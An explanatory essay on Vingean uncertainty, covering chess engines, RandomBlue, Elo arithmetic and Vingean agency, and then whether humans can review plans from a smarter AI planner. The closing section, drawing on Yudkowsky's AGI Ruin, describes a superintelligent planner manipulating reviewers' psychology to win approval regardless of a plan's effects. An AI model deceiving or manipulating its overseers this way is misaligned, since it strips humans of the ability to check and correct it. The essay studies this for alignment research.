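# Vingean uncertainty and the review of plans made by a smarter agent

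## What Vingean uncertainty is and where the idea comes from

Vingean uncertainty is the state of someone who expects a smarter agent to reach its goal but cannot say by which actions. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Its programmers played chess far worse than it did, and in a difficult position they could not have said in advance where it would move. But they knew that it searched through possible continuations and chose the move its search rated highest. They therefore knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to play well, so they could predict the outcome of its moves better than the moves themselves.

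Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), defines the term as the way an observer considering a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident of predicting its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. Both changes increase as the observer's opinion of the program's intelligence rises. For example, a decent club chess player facing a mediocre program can guess many of its moves but has little idea who will win. If the player believes the program is stronger, they can guess fewer of its moves but are more confident that it will win. The program only has to be smarter in the relevant domain, so the idea applies to Deep Blue even though it could only play chess.

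### Vinge's Principle

The first half of the definition rests on a claim called Vinge's Principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains "complicated enough that perfect play is not possible", less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Suppose an amateur could predict Deep Blue's move in every position. The amateur could then play those moves against Kasparov, and would be at least as strong as Deep Blue. Since no amateur is that strong, no amateur can predict all of Deep Blue's moves. For the same reason, anyone who writes a program to play better than they do gives up the ability to predict all its moves.

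This only rules out predicting every move. A beginner can still predict plenty of them, such as the recapture of a queen. It also assumes that anyone who can predict a choice can make it. That is true in chess, where playing a move takes no skill beyond choosing it, but not in football, where a spectator may see the right pass coming and be unable to play it. So the principle applies to skill in choosing, not to skill in carrying out the choice.

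A reader commenting on the entry pointed out that Deep Blue is a program, so a person with enough paper could carry out its steps by hand and arrive at the exact move. This raises the question of how the machine is smarter rather than just faster. The entry's wording partly answers this by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid", and the reader concedes that the hand calculation would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle therefore depends on what someone can work out unaided in the time they have. This matters to anyone who must check a stronger agent's work, since a person with a month and a good computer may be able to follow things they could not follow in an afternoon.

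### From a rejected story to a technical term

The name comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. One of his early stories, "Bookworm, Run!", has as its hero a chimpanzee with an artificially boosted mind. It appears in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates to 1987. In a passage from that book, which Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces at length, Vinge recalls that he never wrote the "important" story, the sequel about the first amplified human. He did once try "something similar", and John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, turned it down. Campbell's letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (It is easy to come away thinking that Campbell rejected the sequel. By Vinge's account there was no sequel to reject.)

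Vinge advised writers to keep the superhuman character offstage, or to show him as a child, in disguise, or after he has gone senile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, later summarized the lesson as Vinge's Law, which says that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He allowed that authors can cheat a little by planting the means of solving a problem several chapters early, giving the character only problems that the character can solve, or decreeing that a clever-looking idea works. Larry Niven, another science fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. It is therefore easier for an author to fake a faster mind than a deeper one, which is the paper-and-pencil objection applied to writing fiction.

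The worry that machines will be unpredictable is older than the anecdote. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which treats unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety, opens with this line. Wiener's line lacks the second half of the idea, confidence about the outcome those strategies will produce.

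Yudkowsky supplied that half in two blog posts, dated 24 and 25 October 2008 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a later discussion thread, summarizes the first post, "Expected Creative Surprises", as being about a special kind of surprise, quite unlike noise, in which unpredictable actions go together with predictable outcomes. In the second, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky does not know what move Kasparov or a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", would play in a given position. Asked to guess, he would choose the best move he could find with his own modest chess skill, so he would give the same guess for both men. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and he explains this as a belief about how the game will end. He puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov than on draws or wins for Mr. G,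 and a game can prove him wrong.

The same post gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at each junction, but would not have got in without being confident of arriving. That confidence requires believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city, but it does not require the visitor to know the streets.

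Some commenters under the post objected. One pointed out that a pinball takes a path nobody can calculate and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Another gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. The temperature of the room is predictable indefinitely, but the times when the heating comes on depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenters are right on one point, that a predictable end reached by an unpredictable path does not prove great intelligence.

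But the cases differ in what the observer is missing. Someone with the temperature readings can predict exactly when the thermostat will switch, because it follows a simple rule. An amateur can see the whole board and still not be able to predict Kasparov's move. As another commenter replied, the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will finish, whereas a list of chances for each of Kasparov's moves leaves out the fact that he is trying to win (a player who picked moves at random from that list would lose). The airport drive is closer to the thermostat than to chess, since a passenger with a map could probably guess most of the turns. It illustrates being confident of a result without knowing the steps, but not being outclassed.

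The word "Vingean" does not occur in *Belief in Intelligence*. It was in use by January 2015, when Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Vingean Reflection*, a report on how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself. Yudkowsky also used the word in his Arbital entries on alignment. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses "Vingean unpredictability" for the case where an agent has options we can't imagine because it is smarter than we are. It adds that an agent can be unpredictable without being smarter, if it searches a part of the space of options that people find hard to handle. Vingean uncertainty is the state of an observer who cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do but expects it to succeed, an expectation that unpredictability alone does not include.

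### What the idea denies

The Arbital entry expressly rejects the idea that nothing can be known about a mind greater than one's own, which is one way to read Campbell's letter. Knowing an agent's goal and expecting it to succeed is already a good deal of knowledge, and the entry also argues that an observer can learn things without knowing the goal. Explorers who found a huge alien machine could infer from its superconducting cables that something needed to move electrical power efficiently, and from the quality of the design that its makers were very intelligent, even if they had no idea what the power was for. An observer can also infer a goal from an agent's past actions. If those actions, however odd, have all had the same kind of consequence, that consequence is probably a goal, and future actions will likely have it too.

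Vinge himself was more pessimistic. He concluded from his failed story that once intelligences greater than ours exist, "the world will pass beyond our understanding", and he compared our position to that of a dog trying to foresee television. His 1993 essay on the technological singularity described a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The concept of Vingean uncertainty includes his observation that we can't predict a smarter agent's individual moves, but not most of his pessimism about predicting outcomes.

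How confident an observer can be about the result depends on how well they know the agent's goal. In chess, the rules define winning, and everybody knows that Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. The explorers can tell that the alien machine serves some purpose well, but this gives them no reason to expect an outcome they would like.

### Tic-tac-toe and rich domains

Vinge's Principle explicitly excludes domains where perfect play is possible. In tic-tac-toe, an adult who has learned the basic strategy never loses, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw. The human might not predict which of two equally good squares it would choose, but the choice wouldn't change the result. The human can see every option the opponent has and knows the best result that any of them can bring.

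Games like this contrast with what the literature calls rich domains. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines these by two conditions, both relative to the observer's intelligence. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for the observer to find all the best ones by searching, and the observer must not be able to use the domain's known workings to easily rule out that some event will happen or that someone could achieve some goal. Chess is a difficult case for this definition. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes real-world chess from "logical" chess, in which the universe consists of a board, two players and unbreakable rules, and he says that logical chess is not rich. Yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov within the rules, and its programmers could not foresee its moves.

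Vinge's Principle avoids this problem because it needs only the first condition. For predicting a stronger agent, a domain is rich enough if the observer does not fully know its best strategies or its rules. The explainer *What is Vinge's principle?* counts any domain as rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it, and chess meets that test.

There is also an exception at the other end. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a problem with one hidden peak in a flat valley, where no partial success points towards the answer. Guessing the combination of a well-made safe is roughly like this. Extra intelligence may not help there, so the observer has no reason to expect the smarter agent to succeed, and the second half of Vingean uncertainty fails.

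Closed, fully understood domains hardly ever turn up in practice if the physical setting counts as part of the domain. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things that a player in a real game of chess can do besides moving the pieces properly: annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, or switch pieces while he looks away. Even tic-tac-toe is closed only while the players confine themselves to the grid. Considering such options is pedantic when the opponent is human, but less so when the agent is much more capable than the person who listed what it could do.

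### The planner, the plan and the reviewer

Suppose that Deep Blue prints its move on a slip of paper, and a club player has to approve the move before it is played. The move gives up a rook. The club player no longer has to predict the move. He can check that it is legal and that it does not allow checkmate next turn, but he cannot see twenty moves ahead to the position that justifies the sacrifice. If he still believes the move is good, it is mostly because Deep Blue proposed it.

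A planner is a system that searches for and proposes a course of action, called the plan. The reviewer is the person or group, less capable than the planner in the domain, who approves or rejects the plan. Arbital discusses a related case, in which an agent builds its own successor and must approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do. Approval in that case can only be a judgement about the successor as an agent. A reviewer who is given a plan seems better off, because they can read its steps.

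How much a reviewer gains from seeing a plan depends on what they can learn by reading its steps. Any fairly long plan leaves some choices for later (if the first supplier refuses, find another), and approving it means accepting whatever the planner then decides. Some plans may also rely on facts the reviewer doesn't know, so the reviewer could read a step that would work and not recognise that it would. A reviewer who can't work out what a plan will do may be relying on trust in the planner when they approve it.

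On the airport drive, the passenger can judge either the friend or the route. A passenger who knows nothing about the street but nods at "left here" is judging the friend. The same passenger would speak up if the friend turned past a sign reading "no through road", and that would be a judgement about the route.

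## How one can be sure of the result and unsure of the moves

An observer can be sure of the result of a chess game against Deep Blue while being unsure of every move, even though the game consists of nothing but its moves. In many other processes that happen in steps, being unsure of every step does mean being unsure of the result. Comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent who plays badly, but whose every move is just as uncertain to the observer, helps show why Deep Blue is different.

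### RandomBlue

Arbital calls such an opponent RandomBlue. At each turn, the observer assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities, so if the observer gave a move 5%, RandomBlue plays it one time in twenty. The observer's predictions for the next move are therefore the same for RandomBlue as for Deep Blue in the same position. But the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance of beating RandomBlue.

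The idea comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises*, in which a computer picks moves at random from Yudkowsky's own guesses about Kasparov. He points out that this machine would play worse than he does. He would always choose the best move he could see, while the machine would choose it only as often as he thought Kasparov would. It would also blunder from time to time, because small chances add up. If the observer leaves 2% each turn for moves that turn out to be dreadful, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of playing at least one of them in forty turns. (Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would sometimes make moves the real Kasparov would never make. A commenter objected that a move with zero probability would never come up in the lottery either, so "never" has to mean "hardly ever".)

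RandomBlue can play badly even when the observer's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration is easy to achieve. An observer who knows nothing can give each of 37 legal moves a 1 in 37 chance, and Deep Blue will make exactly one of them. That observer lacks discrimination, the ability to put high probabilities on the moves Deep Blue makes and low ones on the rest.

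RandomBlue is weaker than Deep Blue because of what the observer can't work out, so it plays better as the observer gets better at predicting Deep Blue's moves. Another commenter imagined Kasparov supplying the probabilities for his own moves, and expected that a player drawing its moves at random according to those probabilities would easily beat any ordinary player. If Kasparov could solve chess, he could assign 100% to a perfect move in every position, and the random player would play perfectly.

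### Ten turns with two moves each

The arithmetic is easier to see in a much smaller game. It lasts ten turns, and each turn offers two moves, left and right. Only one is correct, and a single mistake loses the game. The observer knows all this and knows that the expert always finds the correct move, but can't tell which move that is, so gives each a probability of 50% on every turn.

The expert wins every game. A player who follows the observer's probabilities tosses a coin each turn and wins with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or one game in 1,024. The observer has the same chance of correctly predicting all ten of the expert's moves.

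Since the probabilities for each move are the same for both players, the observer's confidence in the expert must come from something else. The observer doesn't know which move is correct or which move the expert will make, but does know that they are the same move. The coin-tosser's move has no such connection to the correct one. A list of move probabilities leaves this connection out, which is what Arbital means by saying that beliefs about the consequences of an agent's actions are not fully contained in the probabilities of the actions.

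An observer can be sure of the result and unsure of the moves only because the observer lacks logical omniscience, the idealised ability to know at once everything that follows from what one believes. A logically omniscient observer would know from the rules which move was correct on each turn and give it a probability of 100%. A player who chose moves according to those probabilities would then win every game, just as the expert does.

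The same holds for longer games. A logically omniscient observer could multiply the probabilities of the moves to get the probability of each complete game, then add up the probabilities of the games that end in a win. The total would be the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, because the same probabilities go into it. A real observer can't do this calculation, and in the ten-turn game can't even tell which of the 1,024 possible sequences wins.

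Chess puts people in this situation. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), a study of professional players, points out that chess has an optimal strategy and that neither side has any hidden information. Even so, the best engines can't determine the optimal move in the large majority of positions. The exceptions are endgames with very few pieces, and positions where the engine can find a forced mate or a forced draw by repetition.

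Asymmetric information, where one side knows facts that the other doesn't, can make an observer sure of the result and unsure of the moves. If a card under a cup shows the correct move and only the expert has looked at it, even a logically omniscient observer would be at 50/50 on the move and would still expect the expert to win. The passenger on the way to the airport is in this situation, since the driver knows the streets. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested treating the whole matter this way, but a chess player can see everything on the board that Deep Blue can, so a hidden fact can't account for the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue.

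### How a surprising move changes the forecast

A surprising move also means something different from each opponent. Yudkowsky says he would rub his hands if the random player made a move he had thought very unlikely, but groan if a stronger player did, because he would believe the stronger player had a good reason for it.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives this belief a precise form. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer in a domain if its strategy always achieves at least as much of what the agent prefers as the best strategy the observer can think of. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program this way, because the program will not make a mistake that the player could recognise. The program may still be imperfect. The same entry says that people don't dismiss out of hand the claim that a human has found a better move than the engine's,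 and a grandmaster with hours to think has more grounds for that claim than a club player.

Suppose Deep Blue gives up its queen when the observer expected a quiet developing move. According to Arbital, Deep Blue plays the move its search values most highly, so for an unlikely move to be chosen, it must usually be worth a good deal more than the observer thought. The observer should therefore expect the rest of the game to go worse for Deep Blue's opponent.

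The word "usually" matters here, as an example with invented numbers shows. A move's worth is the percentage chance that the player making it wins with good play afterwards. The observer is sure that the quiet move is worth 60. The queen sacrifice is probably a blunder worth 20, but has a one in ten chance of being brilliant and worth 90. Deep Blue will sacrifice the queen only if the move is brilliant. The observer therefore puts Deep Blue's chances at 63 before the move (nine tenths of 60 plus one tenth of 90) and at 90 after seeing the sacrifice. RandomBlue picks its moves by lottery, so if it makes the same sacrifice, the observer learns nothing about the move's quality and still values it at its average of 27 (nine tenths of 20 plus one tenth of 90).

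In a different position, a surprising move by Deep Blue is good news for the observer. Suppose the observer has left a bishop where Deep Blue can take it. The capture looks worth 70 to Deep Blue, but there is a one in ten chance that it leads into a trap the observer hasn't noticed, in which case it is worth only 10. A plain retreat is certainly worth 50. Before the move, the observer estimates Deep Blue's prospects at 68. Deep Blue then retreats, so the observer concludes that the capture was a trap and lowers the estimate to 50. This is consistent with *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, which says an unexpected move means either that the program is about to do exceptionally well or that the move the observer expected was surprisingly bad.

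A surprise from a stronger player is therefore bad news when the observer understood the obvious move and misjudged the strange one. Queen sacrifices tend to be like that. When a strong player declines something that looked free, the observer may have been wrong about the obvious move instead. (A reviewer who finds a strange step in a plan has a further question to settle, which is whether the planner wants what the reviewer wants.)

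### A game against a chess engine

Real chess gives figures for both halves of Vingean uncertainty. The confidence in the result can come from the Elo system, which rates players on their past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, a model of human play at different levels, describe the same lead as roughly a 75% win rate, better than the best record of most top basketball teams. Each further 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.16. An engine with a lead of 1,600 points has eight such steps, which makes the odds 10,000 to 1 and the expected score 0.9999. Even if every half-point it dropped came from a draw, it would win 9,998 games in 10,000.

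A difference of 1,600 rating points is roughly the gap between a good club player and a top chess engine such as Stockfish. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) estimates Stockfish's rating at 3544, so a player 1,600 points weaker would be rated 1944. It gives Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, a rating of 2856 in December 2021. The Elo formula predicts that Stockfish would take about 98% of the points even against him.

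The last decimals of these figures are unreliable. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* notes that the formula ignores the advantage of moving first. The formula also works best for close matches, and a gap of 1,600 points is far outside that range. But people's experience of playing modern engines supports the general conclusion.

The obvious way to guess an engine's move is to pick the best move one can find, which is roughly what people do when they play. The rate at which engines and people choose the same move in the same position is therefore a fair estimate of how often such guesses would be right. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), which introduced the Maia models of human chess, measured this rate on games played on Lichess. It excluded the first ten half-moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with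 under 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish chose the human's move between 33% and 41% of the time. Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, reached 46% at its strongest.

Tang and colleagues later broke the agreement down by the strength of the human players, using a version of Stockfish that searched 15 half-moves deep. The last column below shows each rate raised to the fortieth power, which assumes the moves are independent. Forty moves is close to the length of an ordinary game, since *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) reports an average of 82 half-moves, or 41 moves a side, for games recorded after 2010.

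| Human players | Same move as Stockfish | Chance of 40 correct guesses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Rated up to 1600 | 36.9% | about 5 in 10¹⁸ |
| Rated 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | about 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Rated over 2000 | 44.6% | about 1 in 10¹⁴ |

A club player can therefore be 99.99% sure of the engine's score but have only about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of predicting its moves.

The tiny figure depends heavily on treating the moves as independent. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that agreement rises where a position has only one good move, often a simple recapture, so some games are much easier to predict than others. If one game in a thousand were so forced that the observer guessed each move with 90% success, the overall chance of guessing forty in a row would rise to about 1.5 in 100,000, still far below the observer's confidence in the result. The positions also come from quick games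 between humans, and someone with an hour to guess each of the engine's moves might do better than 40%.

Moves can be hard to predict for reasons other than skill. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a model called Maia-3 on human games to predict people's moves, and it was right 57.1% of the time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a model that does 1.34 percentage points better than Maia-3 on a different set of positions. The newer model takes the players' clocks into account, but its training data and training budget also differ from Maia-3's, so the clocks may not explain the whole lead. People are hard to predict partly because they are inconsistent. As Tang and colleagues point out, even the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position. Predicting a weaker player also means predicting mistakes,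 which takes some psychology as well as chess. The club player, by contrast, has trouble predicting an engine because they can't find the best move.

### What the forecast assumes

To predict the result, the observer has to know the agent's goal. If a programmer reversed one sign in an engine so that it played to lose, the club player who didn't know this would confidently predict the wrong result. The engine's rating wouldn't reveal the change, because the rating measures how well the engine did when it was playing to win.

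The agent also has to be sufficiently better than whatever opposes it, not just better than the observer. A club player watching two top engines play each other cannot predict the moves of either, because both are far stronger than the player. If the engines have equal ratings, each has an expected score of one half, so the club player is unsure of the result too. A rating lead of 50 points raises the stronger engine's expected score only to 0.57.

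Finally, the goal has to be reachable from where the agent starts. Deep Blue cannot win with only a king against a king and queen, however badly its opponent plays. In the ten-turn game, the expert is certain to win only if every turn has a correct move. If both moves lose on turn six, the expert loses, and an observer who didn't know this would wrongly be sure that the expert would win.

Instrumental efficiency doesn't remove the need for any of this, because an efficient agent in a hopeless position does at least as well as the observer could but may still lose. Efficiency isn't strictly necessary either, since an engine that occasionally made a mistake a club player could spot would still win nearly all its games. A commenter on Arbital's entry made a similar point about the wider debate on superintelligence, calling efficiency sufficient for many interesting phenomena and necessary for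 almost none.

### Vingean agency

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, has used the same situation to help explain what an agent is. In his example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as the best plan he can think of would achieve them. Bob can't predict what Alice will do, so he narrows down his expectations by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski calls what Bob sees in Alice "Vingean agency".

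If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left. He treats her action as evidence about the world, much as the club player treats the engine's retreat as evidence of a trap, so he has little need to keep a separate record of her beliefs.

Demski adds that this kind of agency vanishes when the observer understands the agent too well. If Bob learns more than Alice, or becomes better at calculating consequences, he can predict her steps directly and no longer has to reason from her goals. He can also see where she is mistaken, so her turning left is no longer good evidence about the cheese. In intermediate cases, Alice and Bob each know some things the other doesn't. Ants that find food in a kitchen have some Vingean agency for a person who has no idea how they do it, but very little for someone who understands their trails.

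One reader didn't see why the vanishing should count as a problem. Someone who could track every molecule in a helium balloon would also have no use for the notion of density, and this isn't considered a flaw in the notion. Demski replied that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, makes no empirical predictions and fails to connect agency with other notions of optimisation that ought to be closely tied to it. His original post suggests the trouble may arise because the theory describes an agent from the position of someone who can already predict all its decisions, including decisions it will never face. On his view, such a theory misses something about agents that only a more limited observer sees.

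Audere's *Relative Abstracted Agency* lists methods for predicting a target at different points on the spectrum. An amateur predicting a game against Stockfish reasons almost entirely from the engine's goal. A competent player facing an engine they can sometimes beat asks what they would do in its place. Kasparov could also exploit Deep Blue's particular weaknesses, by giving up material to reach slow, positional games. At the far end, an observer with enough computing power simulates the target in full. Audere proposes placing a target on the spectrum by comparing how useful one more bit of information about its goals would be to the observer with how useful one more bit about its physical state would be. Information about physical state is more useful for a rock, and information about goals is more useful for a superintelligence. Commenters asked how to separate the two kinds of information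 in practice, and the post doesn't resolve the question.

### Coins, pinballs and calculation by hand

A commenter in a later discussion of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that coin tosses show the same pattern. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in a thousand tosses the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. The commenter concluded that the unpredictability of single steps has nothing to do with intelligence and could be left out of the discussion.

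One can test such cases, as RandomBlue does, by replacing the system with a lottery that follows the observer's own probabilities for each step and seeing whether the forecast of the result changes. For a fair coin, the replacement is another fair coin, so the forecast stays the same. It also stays the same for a chess player who picks legal moves at random. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* observed that such a player's moves are unpredictable while its defeat is nearly certain. A lottery over the legal moves would lose just as reliably. For Deep Blue, the replacement turns a likely win into a likely loss, so the observer's forecast of a win can't come from their probabilities for its individual moves.

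The pinball example leads to the same conclusion as the coin example. Suppose a simplified machine has ten forks, the ball is equally likely to go left or right at each, and every tube leads down to the hole. The machine and the ten-turn game each have 1,024 possible routes, and the observer is at 50/50 at every fork in both. All the routes through the machine end in the hole, so the result doesn't depend on what determines the ball's direction at each fork. But only one route through the ten-turn game ends in a win, and to expect a player to find it, the observer must believe something about how that player selects moves.

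If an observer who can't see the thermometer gives the heating a 40% chance of being on at any moment, replacing the thermostat with a lottery that turns the heating on 40% of the time, regardless of temperature, will let the room drift away from 20°C. The thermostat therefore passes the test, as Deep Blue does. So the test detects steps chosen to produce a result using something the observer lacks, but it doesn't measure how cleverly they are chosen.

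The objection that a person could calculate a program's moves by hand is correct in principle. Suppose the engine examines a hundred million positions before it moves. A person who worked through one position a second, without sleeping, would find the move in a little over three years. They would then know it for certain and could play it themselves. Vinge's Principle still holds, because a person with the program, paper and that much time for each move plays as well as the engine.

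A copy of the engine on a laptop does the same job in seconds, provided that it runs with identical settings and no randomness. Someone with that laptop can know the engine's next move in advance. Without it, they have to go back to reasoning from the engine's goal. Predicting the move, whether with the laptop or through the three years of arithmetic, doesn't necessarily help them see why it is good.

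## The view that approving the plan is trusting the planner

Vinge's Principle is about predicting moves before seeing them, whereas a reviewer has the plan in front of them. The principle therefore leaves open how much a weaker player can learn about a move once they see it.

Reviewers can sometimes learn everything that matters by checking the plan. A club player may spend an hour on a checkmate-in-three puzzle without finding the answer. Once shown the answer, the player can go through the few possible replies and confirm within minutes that each one ends in mate. The player doesn't need to trust whoever found the solution, even though they could not have predicted it. They can't check the rook sacrifice on Deep Blue's slip of paper in this way.

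The view that approving a plan amounts to trusting the planner follows from Vinge's Principle only if plans made by a much more capable planner are usually like the rook sacrifice. Yudkowsky, the view's best-known defender, supports that claim with the idea of strong uncontainability.

### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when it can find options that an observer would not have thought of. Suppose someone in the tenth century wants a cool house in summer. They might build it somewhere colder, or divert a stream through the living room. A neighbour who had never thought of diverting the stream would understand the idea as soon as they heard it. This is the weak form of uncontainability, which goes away once the observer is shown the plan.

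Showing the neighbour an air conditioner would not be enough. Its motor compresses a gas, which makes the gas hot. The gas gives off that heat outdoors, then expands and turns cold, and a fan blows the indoor air over the cold pipes. A tenth-century householder with an exact drawing of the machine would see pipes, a fan and a sealed box. Without knowing how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, they would have no reason to expect cold air. Even someone who dreamed up the exact blueprint by chance would not expect it to work. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it can use options of this sort, which the observer would not expect to work even when shown them. (Yudkowsky sets the example in the eleventh century in one text and the thirteenth in another.)

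The householder could miss a danger as easily as a benefit. If the drawing specified ammonia as the gas, they would not know that a leak in a closed bedroom could kill the family. To judge whether the plan will work and whether it will do harm, they can only go by what they think of the person who brought the drawing. Strong uncontainability is meant to show in this way that a reviewer who could not have predicted a plan may also be unable to evaluate it after reading it.

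Yudkowsky's example assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains it to the householder. Running it for a few minutes would show whether it cools the air. An explanation would take longer, but people in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as a modern engineer and could presumably have learned the physics, which a chimpanzee could not. It is an open question whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like the householder or the chimpanzee.

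Neither remedy is always available. A reviewer can try out a plan only if it works on a small scale and someone can stop it. An explanation usually has to come from the planner, so the reviewer must either check it too or take it on trust.

### How likely strong uncontainability is

People understand some rich domains only in part, which is one reason to expect strong uncontainability. Human psychology, for example, is very complicated, and much of it is not yet understood. The tricks people have found for exploiting it have often been surprising, and there are probably more to find.

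A historical argument supports the same view. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though people in both centuries were human. It is very unlikely that we are the first generation to have found all the laws of the universe. But this argument assumes that the planner would be ahead of us by something like a thousand years of progress. The development of twentieth-century air conditioners depended on a very large number of experiments as well as on thinking, and a planner that had only read what people had already written might not have as many new facts to work with.

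Some domains seem to be understood well enough to count against strong uncontainability. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from molecular behaviour, so they can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large, old universe, gives weaker evidence of the same kind. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a superintelligence is very unlikely to overturn the physical laws we know. Its inventions would have to obey those laws, so they might look familiar to us.

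These arguments show limits on what a planner could do, so a reviewer can reject a plan whose intended result is impossible. They help much less with a plan that stays within the known laws. A chemist may know every law that governs a new molecule and still have to test it to find out whether it is poisonous. A club player knows all the rules of chess but can't tell whether the rook sacrifice works. Both lack logical omniscience, so they haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know.

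How much a reviewer can recognise therefore depends on the domain as well as the planner. No agent is strongly uncontainable at tic-tac-toe if it can only mark squares. A reviewer can judge a plan to rearrange a warehouse better than a plan to release an engineered microbe, even if the same planner wrote both.

### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues against relying on inspection. The essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason across the whole range of human subjects, will kill everyone. Points 28, 29, 30 and 36 concern whether people can check what such a machine proposes.

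He has in mind a plan for a "pivotal" act, one that would stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to indicate roughly how much power such an act would take. If people could already do something like this, they would not need an AGI for it, so the plan has to be one they could not have made themselves.

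1. The planner is smarter than the reviewers in the domain, so it searches options that they do not, and they cannot foresee everything it might do.
2. Its plan takes effect through the real world, which the reviewers know only in part.
3. A plan that the reviewers could not have made uses facts they lack. At the very least, the planner knows that this series of actions leads to the result they want, which they did not know before.
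4. Reading the plan therefore does not tell the reviewers what its results will be.

Point 36 illustrates this with the air conditioner and then turns to the human mind. People poorly understand why brains are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. Yudkowsky concludes that someone up against a superintelligence in this domain should expect to lose to "magic", meaning a strategy they would not understand even if they saw it. He is discussing attempts to keep an AI sealed inside a computer, but the point also applies to reviewers because they have to read the plan. A planner that understood them well enough could word the plan to win their approval regardless of what the plan did.

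The weakest step is from the missing facts to the conclusion. In the checkmate puzzle, the solver also knew something the club player did not, but the player could confirm that the moves force mate as soon as they saw them. People can recognise a fact they didn't know beforehand. The conclusion therefore needs a stronger version of premise 3, in which the reviewer can't get the missing facts from the plan, just as the householder can't get the relation between pressure and temperature from the drawing. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that people can often judge a plan they could not have produced.

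Yudkowsky argues against expecting too much from judgement of that kind. If we can fully understand an AI's actions before it takes them, including all their effects, then the AI is, in his words, "much weaker than humans in that domain". He adds that nobody could guarantee such understanding even of a hostile human who was equally smart and trying to fool them. An auditor, for example, can miss a fraud by an accountant no cleverer than she is.

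The remark can't hold for every domain. An adult can fully understand the moves of a perfect tic-tac-toe player, who plays at least as well as the adult. The remark is plausible in rich domains, but largely because understanding all the effects is a high standard. Nobody knows all the effects of a new bridge or a change in tax law, but the people who vote on them still learn something by reading the proposal.

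Yudkowsky also says that no output of an AGI is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for people to check before they use it. He treats this as a case of a more general claim, that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. He supports the general claim by saying that nobody has named such an act and there is no reason why one should exist, so one good example would refute him. He says that nothing on his whole list is impossible to solve in principle, but that people are not on course to solve it in time.

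### Learning nothing and learning too little

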